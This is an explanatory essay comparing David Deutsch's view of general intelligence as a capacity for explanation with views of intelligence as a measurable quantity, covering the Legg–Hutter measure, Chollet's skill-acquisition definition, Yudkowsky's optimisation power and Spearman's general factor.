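# Is general intelligence a quantity machines can exceed, or a capacity for explanation?

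## The question and the positions on it

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problems, including new ones. Human beings have it, and researchers have tried to give it to machines since the 1950s, but they disagree about what it is. Some treat it as a quantity that a machine could have more of than any person. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch treats it as the capacity to create explanations, meaning accounts of what is there, what it does, and how and why. He holds that a mind either has this capacity or lacks it, that people already have it in full, and that nothing could have more of it.

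The two positions interpret chess programs differently. Chess federations rate players by their results, and on a similar scale the best programs rate far above every human. But these programs contain no explanation of what chess is for, while a person who loses every game to them can still ask why anyone plays, give an answer, and invent a better game. People who think of intelligence as a quantity see a very high score on one narrow task and wonder what will happen as machines reach such scores on more and more tasks. Those who follow Deutsch think that no number of high scores amounts to the losing player's capacity to explain and invent.

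### Three questions

Arguments about machine intelligence often treat three separate questions as one. Can a machine have general intelligence? Can any mind, biological or artificial, be superior in kind to the human mind, and not merely faster or better informed? Are current AI systems progressing toward either?

Deutsch answers yes, no and no. He is not a sceptic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general intelligence, though people sometimes take him for one because of the last answer. His essay "Creative blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form, argues that AGI must be possible because a suitable computer program can imitate anything that physical objects do, brains included. He is equally firm that nothing lies beyond AGI. When the podcaster Joseph Walker asked him about the possibility of AGI in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First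 Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said of any such program that "the maximum it could possibly be is an AGI".

Deutsch likes present AI systems. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast conversation, he guessed that large language models, the text-producing networks behind most leading AI systems, let him write about twice as fast. He thought they were going in "a great direction", but one "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the summary of an earlier Cambridge talk by Deutsch and Siskin, also lists the claim that AI, as a kind of program, is the opposite of AGI.

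His reason is that an ordinary program is good to the extent that it does what its makers specified, whereas a creative one must be able to depart from the specification. He gave Walker the example of a hypothetical machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity, with its thinking confined to the subjects that then looked relevant. Nobody would have included the properties of the uranium atom, so the machine could never have invented nuclear power. He concludes that a machine cannot be both creative and obedient. The psychologist Steven Pinker, his partner in that dialogue, replied that a machine might need unlimited freedom in what it considers and still have fixed goals, as a thermostat does. Deutsch answered that a creative system must choose between approaches, and so needs values that it can revise. The uranium example supports his claim that a creative machine's knowledge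 can't be restricted in advance, but it gives much less support to the claim that its goals must be open too, which is the part Pinker doubted.

### Universal computers

Deutsch's yes and his first no both start from computational universality, the ability of a single computer to run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, without a change of hardware. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. He showed that one such device could imitate any other if its tape held a description of that other device, followed by the device's data.

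Computational universality is now cheap enough to use in household appliances. Deutsch told Walker that fifty years ago, a washing machine had a circuit board that could only run washing machines. Microprocessors then became so cheap that manufacturers preferred to program a universal chip for the job.

In the 1980s Deutsch applied the idea to physics. He proved, as he put it to Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files III*, that if quantum theory is true, then Turing's conjecture is true in physics. A universal computer can then simulate any physical object to any desired accuracy. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does.

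This shows that a program exists, but not how to write it. It also doesn't distinguish people from machines. In the Sana conversation, Deutsch treated the human brain, the chess engine and the language model as equivalent hardware, since a person can work through the steps of any computation by mental arithmetic. He said the whole difference was in the program. Pinker raised a practical reservation, that nobody should try to play video games on a washing machine's chip. Deutsch granted the point for hardware that handles input and output. But "given enough time and memory" is a large condition for thinking too, and much of the disagreement over superintelligence depends on how much weight people give it.

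### Four positions

One view is that intelligence is a scale on which people occupy one stretch, with much room above them. The standard statement of this view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every field of thought. Bostrom distinguishes a mind that does what ours do, only much faster, from one made up of a great many minds working together. He calls a third kind quality superintelligence, meaning a mind at least as fast as ours and qualitatively far smarter. Deutsch denies that this last kind is possible.

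Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued for such a scale earlier. In a 2008 paper on AI and global risk, he wrote that the village idiot and Einstein, whom we treat as the two ends of the intelligence scale, are nearly the same point on a scale of all possible minds. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published by the institute, is his long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast a machine that improves its own design might become more intelligent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula in 2007 that assigns every possible agent a number for its intelligence. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Legg as expecting a superintelligent AI to be "something approaching absolute power".

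In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, Shapira briefly defines intelligence as these writers use the word. He calls it "a quantifiable property that algorithms have", namely skill at hitting tiny, valuable targets in enormous spaces of possibilities. Winning chess moves are such targets, and Shapira would say good scientific theories are too.

Deutsch denies that the second case differs from the first only in degree. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that can be created or understood. He described this universality to Naval as the power to reach any idea and then criticise it. In his view, a single threshold separates minds with that power from minds without it, and people have already crossed it. Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast on Deutsch's work and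 shared the interviewing with Naval, gave an example of what this power makes possible. Asteroids strike planets all over the universe. If an astronomer saw a planet whose asteroids were being turned away, Hall argued, only explanatory creativity could account for it, not biology or chance. Deutsch explained why in the same interview. Evolution moves by small changes, each of which has to leave a living organism, and strikes millions of years apart exert no steady pressure towards a defence. A person who understands the problem can design a rocket to solve it without building every useless intermediate version.

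On this view, people can still differ in what they achieve. "Creative blocks", in the Oxford Martin School version, allows that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. Deutsch also agrees that an AGI on fast hardware would get through more pure mathematics in a day. But he told Sana that people can use fast computers too, and that an astronomer who needs three years of satellite data must wait three years, however fast they think.

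Some who share his outlook go further and find the idea of a higher kind of mind self-defeating. According to *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom* (2016), a qualitatively different intelligence would mean that science and critical discussion are not universal methods of finding truth, yet Bostrom uses those methods to make his case. This doesn't show that the idea is self-defeating, because a method can work well on the question of what machines may become and still fail to reach every truth.

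Pinker rejects the scale and sees little value in the threshold. He told Walker that intelligence is a gadget, a mechanism or set of mechanisms that solves certain problems in certain surroundings and fails at others. He blames IQ testing for the idea that intelligence is a potent substance, which Einstein had more of than the average person and which engineers might purify and pour into a computer. He says engineers and evolution both specialise because specialists are more efficient, and he sees no point in hoping that ChatGPT will one day drive a car. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao makes a similar argument against Deutsch's favourite analogy, which compares general intelligence to a computer's ability to run every program. That ability is a precise kind of generality, and Rao thinks it is invalid to assume that "general" means the same thing when applied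 to intelligence. He does not believe that humans are general intelligences either.

One can also accept that there is a threshold and still hold that intelligence varies in amount beyond it. In *Life 3.0* (2017) the physicist Max Tegmark describes universal intelligence as the ability to acquire general intelligence given data and resources, and he still expects that machines could go far beyond the human level. An early home computer and a modern data centre can in principle run the same programs, but the first would need more than a human lifetime for work the second finishes in hours. Minds past the threshold might differ in the same way. Deutsch can accept the comparison for speed and memory, since he thinks people can get more of both. The remaining dispute is whether pencils, computers and libraries could always make up the gap, or whether some thoughts require holding so much in one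 mind at once that humans, though capable of them in principle, would never have them.

The choice between these views has consequences for what one should expect to see.

| Position | Superintelligence | Larger AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A scale with room above us | Possible, and perhaps far above people in kind | Higher scores on more tasks, which could carry machines past us; holders differ on whether size alone is enough |
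| A threshold nobody can surpass in kind | At most faster or more numerous minds, with no wider reach than ours | Better tools, and no AGI until someone explains how minds create explanations |
| No single thing to measure | A confused idea, though machines may beat people at one task after another | Gains where the design suits the task |
| A threshold, then differences of degree | A mind like ours in principle and far out of our reach in practice | Little change in kind before the threshold, very large gains after it |

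The positions also lead to different policies. People who expect a mind far above ours mostly ask how anyone could control it. Deutsch told Walker that AGIs would be people with rights, that making them compute for us would be slavery, and that an AGI disaster would most likely be a slave revolt.

### The training of language models

Whether larger models are on the way to general intelligence depends partly on what their training does. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its makers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the token *x*ₜ that does come next in the text, the penalty is

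−ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, makes the change, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. Regularities that help with the prediction build up in the weights without anyone entering grammar or geography.

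In a later stage, developers have the model produce whole answers and give each one a score, called the reward. The score may come from another network trained on which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, it often comes from a program that compares the final result with a known one or runs the code. Training then makes the token sequences that scored well more probable and the others less probable. Prediction trains the model to match text that people have already written, but reward can strengthen a line of reasoning that appears nowhere in the training text, as long as the model sometimes produces it and the result passes the check. The common complaint that these systems only recombine human writing therefore applies more to the first stage than to the second.

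Joel Hellermark, the founder of Sana, put a similar argument to Deutsch. He had in mind AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by reinforcement, and he asked whether AI would go beyond existing human knowledge in the same way. Deutsch's reply, in the Sana transcript, did not address training. He expected AI to speed up progress as printing and the internet had, and saw no reason why having AGIs around would be better than having more people. But he had written about reward long before. "Creative blocks" dismisses the idea of an AGI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, and likens it to treating infectious disease by balancing the bodily humours. Deutsch objects to the notion that ideas come from outside the mind at all, so adding a reward to the data does not answer his objection.

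### The debate since 2011

When David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* appeared, its pessimism about existing AI was easy to defend. Turing had predicted in 1950 that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke had expected thinking machines by 2001. In 2012, Deutsch's "Creative blocks" declared that the field had made no progress at all in six decades and that nobody was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Deutsch blamed philosophy, arguing that researchers had missed Karl Popper's account of knowledge, in which ideas begin as guesses and improve as people find and remove errors. But he was more hopeful about the future. Humans have general intelligence and apes do not, yet the genetic difference is small, so he thought a single idea might be all that was missing.

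Bostrom's book shifted the argument to machines more intelligent than humans. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in *Futures*, said that it set a higher standard for a subject previously confined mostly to conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. One critical response, the Idle Words talk *Superintelligence* (2016), set out the premises that Bostrom's conclusion needs, beginning with the existence of thinking minds, which Deutsch would accept.

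In January 2022 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether AIs will be smarter than humans. In his notes to the episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, Patel points to his own essay arguing against Deutsch on AI. After ChatGPT was released late that year, interviewers repeatedly asked Deutsch what present systems are, and his answer hardly changed. He told Sana that the sign of AGI he was waiting for was a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a program with the property it described would have it, rather than anything in a machine. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he has also agreed that a feat by a machine could convince him, in reply to a test proposed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman.

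Others did change their minds. In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a note by Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem that Knuth had been working on for several weeks. Knuth called this a dramatic advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and said that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. A follower of Deutsch could point out that Knuth supplied both the problem and the conjecture that the solution confirmed, but that is a much narrower claim than "no progress whatever". The only record of Deutsch's own view that spring is a blogger's paraphrase. *Quantum Physicist on the AI Bottleneck* (2026) reports the same view he held in 2012, that a true AI would create new explanations and would be more like a person than a tool.

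## Defining intelligence as a quantity

Treating intelligence as a quantity requires a rule for deciding which of two minds has more of it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most general rule so far, a formula derived from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Other writers instead measure how efficiently an agent learns, or how improbable its successes are. Each rule ranks some minds sensibly but depends on somebody's decision about which problems count.

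### The Legg–Hutter measure

In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent then chooses an action. In chess, the observations would be board positions and the reward would come with a win. Legg and Hutter compare the use of rewards to research on animals. Researchers can't tell a rat the goal of an experiment, so they reward the behaviour they want, and in 2007 one couldn't assume that a machine would understand instructions either.

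The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) is a weight, which halves with every additional bit of program. A program can be short in one programming language and long in another, so *K* has a definite value only after someone has picked a universal computer to run the programs. This computer is the reference machine.

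There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to credit agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests do something similar. Almost everyone who has to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, but the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then 58 for *k* = 5. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor may be good advice in our world, but the formula covers every computable world, and it's less clear why the simple ones should matter more.

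The formula ranks some simple agents as one would hope. An agent that acts at random scores low. A program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, because many environments have regularities it can exploit. The table program also scores higher than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else.

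AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had described earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would be on the scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, so they suggest that a person's score might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms.

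They present the formula as a definition and leave a practical test for later. One could write random programs, use each as an environment, and weight the results by program length. But Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that one can compute the measure only asymptotically, through ever closer approximations with no final answer, so building a test from it is not straightforward. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more broadly, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She proposes adapting those that psychologists use on babies and animals.

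### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there were only three environments and two agents. Agent A is very good in the first environment and poor in the others, while agent B is mediocre in the first and good in the others. The shortest programs for the three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one reference machine, and 1, 3 and 3 bits long on another.

| Environment | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine | A's reward | B's reward |
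|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55, so B is more intelligent. On the second machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.50 and B scores 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.45, so A is more intelligent. The order reverses because the program for the second environment is one bit longer on the second machine, even though both agents behave the same as before in every environment.

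Any universal computer can imitate any other if it has a translation program, so switching machines changes *K* by at most the length of that program. For many purposes this hardly matters, since a thousand extra bits add little to a description a billion bits long. In the intelligence formula, however, *K* is an exponent, so a thousand extra bits can divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

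In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine puts that agent as close as one likes to the top of the scale. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, such as doing nothing, but gives no reward after the first departure from it. If this environment has a short enough program, it dominates the sum, and any agent that departs from the policy loses nearly all of its score. AIXI can be made to score near zero in a similar way, by working out its first action and giving most of the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and every other action leads to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

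These machines may seem rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require a short translation program between the reference machine and some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to avoid any choice by looking for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they imitate one another, but no such distribution exists.

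The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem for measuring agents than for measuring predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that when a program of this family predicts a computable sequence, switching reference machines changes the number of its errors only by a constant. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it learns of its mistakes. An agent that starts out expecting disaster from every unfamiliar action never tries one, so it never learns that this expectation was wrong.

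An agent that did at least as well as another in every environment, and better in at least one, would score higher on any reference machine, because all the weights are positive. Economists call an option Pareto optimal if no alternative beats it in this way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that Hutter had proved AIXI to be Pareto optimal, but adds that people still wouldn't want AIXI to drive their cars, since a system with built-in knowledge of roads would do better on Earth. Leike and Hutter then showed that every agent is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does when their behavior first differs. Even a clever agent therefore does worse than a stupid one in some environment, so we can say that one mind surpasses another only if we leave some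 environments out.

### Efficiency in acquiring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that tests of machine intelligence should cover the tasks that matter to people, since these are the only ones we can meaningfully assess. He therefore restricts the environments and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all possible agents on one absolute scale.

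His other departure is to separate intelligence from skill. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is an ability to learn many other things. A machine may play well because its makers wrote the knowledge into the program, or because they supplied so many examples that almost every situation resembles one it has already seen. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill in these ways. His example is a program that stores situations with good responses and answers each new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game but would hardly generalise at all.

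François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has encountered before. In the formal version, the system first goes through a training phase, in which it produces a program for the task, receives feedback on the program's responses, and revises it. In the evaluation phase, the final program faces new situations without further help from the system, and its average score is its skill. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time, the one that produces the more skilful program is more intelligent. This definition explains better than a total of rewards why a child who learns a new game in ten minutes seems more intelligent than a program that needs a million games to reach the same level.

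Chollet's definition still requires choices. He measures prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of programs, so he too needs a reference machine, and somebody must decide how much each task is worth. He accepts this and calls the value of one range of tasks over another subjective. He also says that other definitions may be valid and that his own need only be useful for research, including the design of his ARC puzzles, which test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

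Contrary to Deutsch, Chollet writes that general intelligence is "not a binary property" but a spectrum, and that human intelligence covers a small part of it. He compares it to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and climbing, so one could derive a general fitness factor from their results, but nobody would infer that the human body can cope with the surface of Venus. As evidence for similar limits on the mind, he cites the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. People do nearly as well as the best methods when there are few points on a flat map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People can also fit shapes together in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and can't do it in four.

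These are limits on what people can do at a glance or with a pencil, which isn't what Deutsch means by universality. People who can't picture a four-dimensional shape have used algebra to work out four-dimensional geometry, and people devised the rule that finds long routes better than they do. Chollet anticipates part of this reply, allowing that pooling many people or giving them external tools makes human intelligence more general, but he thinks the gain is incremental and short of universality. The studies he cites can't settle this, because they compare performance on particular problems without testing whether a person with unlimited time and paper could come to understand them. They do support his more modest point that nothing about human efficiency makes it an upper bound.

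### Hitting small targets

Yudkowsky's way of measuring intelligence, which Shapira's talk of tiny targets in enormous spaces follows, starts from the result and asks how hard it would be to achieve by chance. One takes all the possible outcomes of a situation and ranks them by how much the agent wants them. Then one finds the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome the agent actually brought about. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is

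−log₂(number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of possible outcomes).

Yudkowsky measures optimisation power in bits, which increase as the agent's target becomes a smaller share of the possible outcomes. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions and only one is solved, so solving it counts as about 65 bits. Winning a lottery with a chance of one in 14 million counts as about 24 bits, so a single success is weak evidence of optimisation power, and an agent has to succeed repeatedly. A child who has memorised a method for the cube gets the same 65 bits as a robot that solves it in under a second. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as optimisation power that uses few resources and works in many different domains.

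The cube is an easy case because everyone agrees on how to count its positions. For a good dinner, one could count recipes or arrangements of molecules, and the second count would give far more bits for the same meal. The result depends on the choice of what to count, just as the result of the Legg–Hutter formula depends on the choice of reference machine.

Scientific theories raise a further difficulty. One can describe Newton's theory of gravity as a tiny target among all strings of symbols of the same length. But calculating optimisation power requires ranking those strings from better to worse, and before Newton nobody could have written down a ranking that placed his theory near the top. Deutsch would object that ranking theories by how well they predict the data leaves out whether they explain anything. So optimisation power can describe a discovery after it has been made, but not how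 the discoverer came to know what a good theory would look like.

### Objections to a single quantity

Pinker objects to a scale because he sees intelligence as a set of mechanisms suited to particular problems. In his dialogue with Deutsch, he first called intelligence an algorithm. Deutsch pointed out that an algorithm must halt with the answer it was designed to compute, whereas a person who sets out to solve a physics problem may come back after a year and say that it is insoluble. Pinker agreed and said he meant only a mechanism. In Walker's transcript, he also says he prefers specialised systems because a lot of intelligence depends on particular knowledge and goals.

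Pinker's objection is a good argument against inferring from a score what produced it. The Legg–Hutter formula doesn't depend on what goes on inside an agent, so a collection of ten thousand specialised programs could in principle get the same score as one general learner. If the mind is more like the collection, improving one program won't improve the others, and no single adjustment can make a mind twice as good at everything. Test results can show how far abilities rise and fall together in people and in machines. But the objection doesn't imply that the collection can't outperform a person, which it might do one program at a time.

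Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about self-improving machines, made a related point with a parody. Someone discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become better at business, politics and making friends, and also at the theory itself, and before long he rules the world. The story is silly because "better" expresses our approval of many different things, and there is no reason to expect one discovery to improve them all. Hanson suspects that when people predict an intelligence explosion, they mean little more by "intelligence" than betterness at mental tasks.

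Yudkowsky could answer that his measure, how small a target an agent hits, doesn't depend on whether we approve of the agent's aims. But counting an agent's successes doesn't identify a common cause of them. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against the inference from "this machine is more intelligent" to "this machine will be better at making itself more intelligent". That inference needs evidence that improvement at one kind of mental task carries over to designing minds. Like Pinker's, the objection doesn't count against the claim that a machine might be better than people at every mental task we can list.

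Some critics claim that mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, according to which any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that a predictor sees a string of 0s and 1s and must guess the next digit. For each string that continues with a 0, another, identical up to that point, continues with a 1. If all possible continuations count equally, every method of guessing is right half the time on average, including one that always predicts a break in the pattern.

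The theorem is correct, but it applies only if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't weight environments equally, so the theorem has no bearing on their formula. Chollet observes that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, doesn't present us with a uniform spread of problems. These replies succeed, but they depend on giving some problems more weight than others, and as the toy case showed, the weights can decide which agent scores higher. A mind can be intelligent for a world like ours, which is all that most people mean, but there is no weighting that every possible agent would have reason to accept.

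### LeCun and Hassabis

The same issues came up in a public argument in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. His main example was chess, which he said people are bad at because, unlike machines, they don't have the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Fast Company (2025) quotes a more fundamental argument from the same podcast, that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many that we can't imagine, so our generality is an illusion.

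Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it faces, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, human brains and the large neural networks behind current AI are both approximate Turing machines. The Decoder reports that he was more impressed that people had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

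Hassabis is right that poor play at chess doesn't refute generality. LeCun's examples are all problems that people understand well enough to write programs for, so they show that people are slow or forgetful at certain tasks, not that there are tasks they can't do. His argument that some problems are unimaginable to people would be a stronger objection, but he can't give an example without imagining it, so the lack of examples isn't evidence for or against him.

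Hassabis moves too quickly from Turing machines to learning. A universal computer can run any program that someone supplies, but that doesn't mean it can find the program for itself. A washing machine's chip, for example, is approximately a Turing machine, but it doesn't learn. In Walker's transcript, Deutsch tells Pinker that the main thing a universal machine would lack is knowledge, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the right program.

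Neither Hassabis nor LeCun has treated their dispute as a judgement of current AI systems. Fortune (2026) reports that a month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis called these systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and both men denied that language models were a path to it. In February LeCun repeated in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* that people are "extremely specialised", citing route planning and equation solving as further examples. He also called adaptability the hallmark of true intelligence. This is close to Chollet's definition and suggests that LeCun objects more to the word "general" than to comparing minds.

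### What "more intelligent" requires

People arguing about superintelligence often assume more about measurement than their arguments require. Scales differ in how much information they give. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as when geologists rank minerals by which scratches which. An interval scale also makes distances meaningful, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, although 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale adds a true zero, which makes it meaningful to say that one plank is twice as long as another.

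Chess ratings are close to an interval scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them anywhere on the scale, but a rating of zero doesn't mean no chess ability. IQ is a weaker scale. Test makers compare people's results with those of a population and fit them to a bell curve with an average of 100. An IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70, and ten points probably don't represent the same amount of anything at both ends of the scale. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure partly because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and because a population of machines would change too fast to serve as a standard. If the reference machine and the rewards are fixed, their score behaves like a ratio scale of weighted expected reward. If the reference machine varies, even the order of the machines'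 scores can change.

Different claims about machine intelligence require different scales. The claim that an AI will be a thousand times more intelligent than a person requires a ratio scale, and no measure gives that phrase a meaning independent of the tester's choices. Yudkowsky's remark that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on the scale of minds is about distances, so it requires at least an interval scale. The claim that machines exceed humans requires no overall scale. It is true if, on an agreed list of tasks, the machine does at least as well as people at every task and better at one or more. Checking this means comparing results on each task separately, without adding chess scores to translation scores or assuming that one quantity lies behind both.

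Given such a list, Pinker's and Hanson's objections no longer apply, because a bundle of unrelated mechanisms can be better on every item. But the list has to be limited, since Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than another across all computable environments. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is looser than this standard because it requires superiority in almost every field rather than all of them, so people may disagree about how much the exceptions matter. It is also stricter because it requires the machine to greatly outperform us, which depends on some notion of distance within each field.

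Deutsch could accept that a machine exceeds people in this sense. If the list includes creating explanations, and one either has that ability or lacks it, a machine that has it would equal people on that item and could still exceed them in speed, memory and arithmetic. If the list doesn't include it, a machine could exceed people on every item and still not be an AGI by his definition.

None of the formal measures requires an agent to explain anything. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", and say that they don't care whether an agent gets its results from a clever algorithm or from an unfeasibly large table of stored answers. Chollet's evaluation checks a program's responses to new situations, but doesn't require the program to explain why they are correct. Optimisation power depends only on the outcome. An agent could therefore score very high on any of these measures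 without explaining what is there and how it works, unless doing well in enough unfamiliar situations requires such an explanation. Legg and Hutter allow for that possibility, saying that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined environment, then their measure is in part a measure of understanding. Deutsch's view implies that the effect is very large, since on his account no machine without the power to explain could have got from the steam engine to the uranium atom.

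## What test scores show about people and AI systems

Nobody can compute a Legg–Hutter score for a person. The main evidence that human intelligence is a quantity comes from mental tests, because people who do well at one kind of test tend to do well at the others. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has used such results against Deutsch, arguing that if everyone has general intelligence in full, it is puzzling that people's scores differ so much and so consistently. Researchers have found the same correlation between tests in the scores of language models.

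### The general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly and 0 if there is no such tendency. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between schoolchildren's results in several subjects and their ability to tell musical pitches apart. These are four of his six measures:

| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Pitch |
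|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.45 | |
| Loading on the general factor | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Every correlation is positive, even the one between classics and pitch discrimination, although studying Latin doesn't teach people to tell notes apart. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it in nearly every set of mental tests since.

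Spearman proposed that all the tests draw on one common element, the general factor or *g*. In his model, the standardised score of person *j* on test *i* has two parts:

*z*ᵢⱼ = λᵢ*g*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *g*ⱼ is the person's standing on the general factor, λᵢ is the test's loading, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever affects that test alone. If the *e* terms for different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Factor analysis finds the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. For classics and mathematics the product is 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72, and Spearman observed 0.70. For mathematics and pitch it is 0.50, and he observed 0.45. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores) that is associated with the factor, which is 92% for classics and 45% for pitch.

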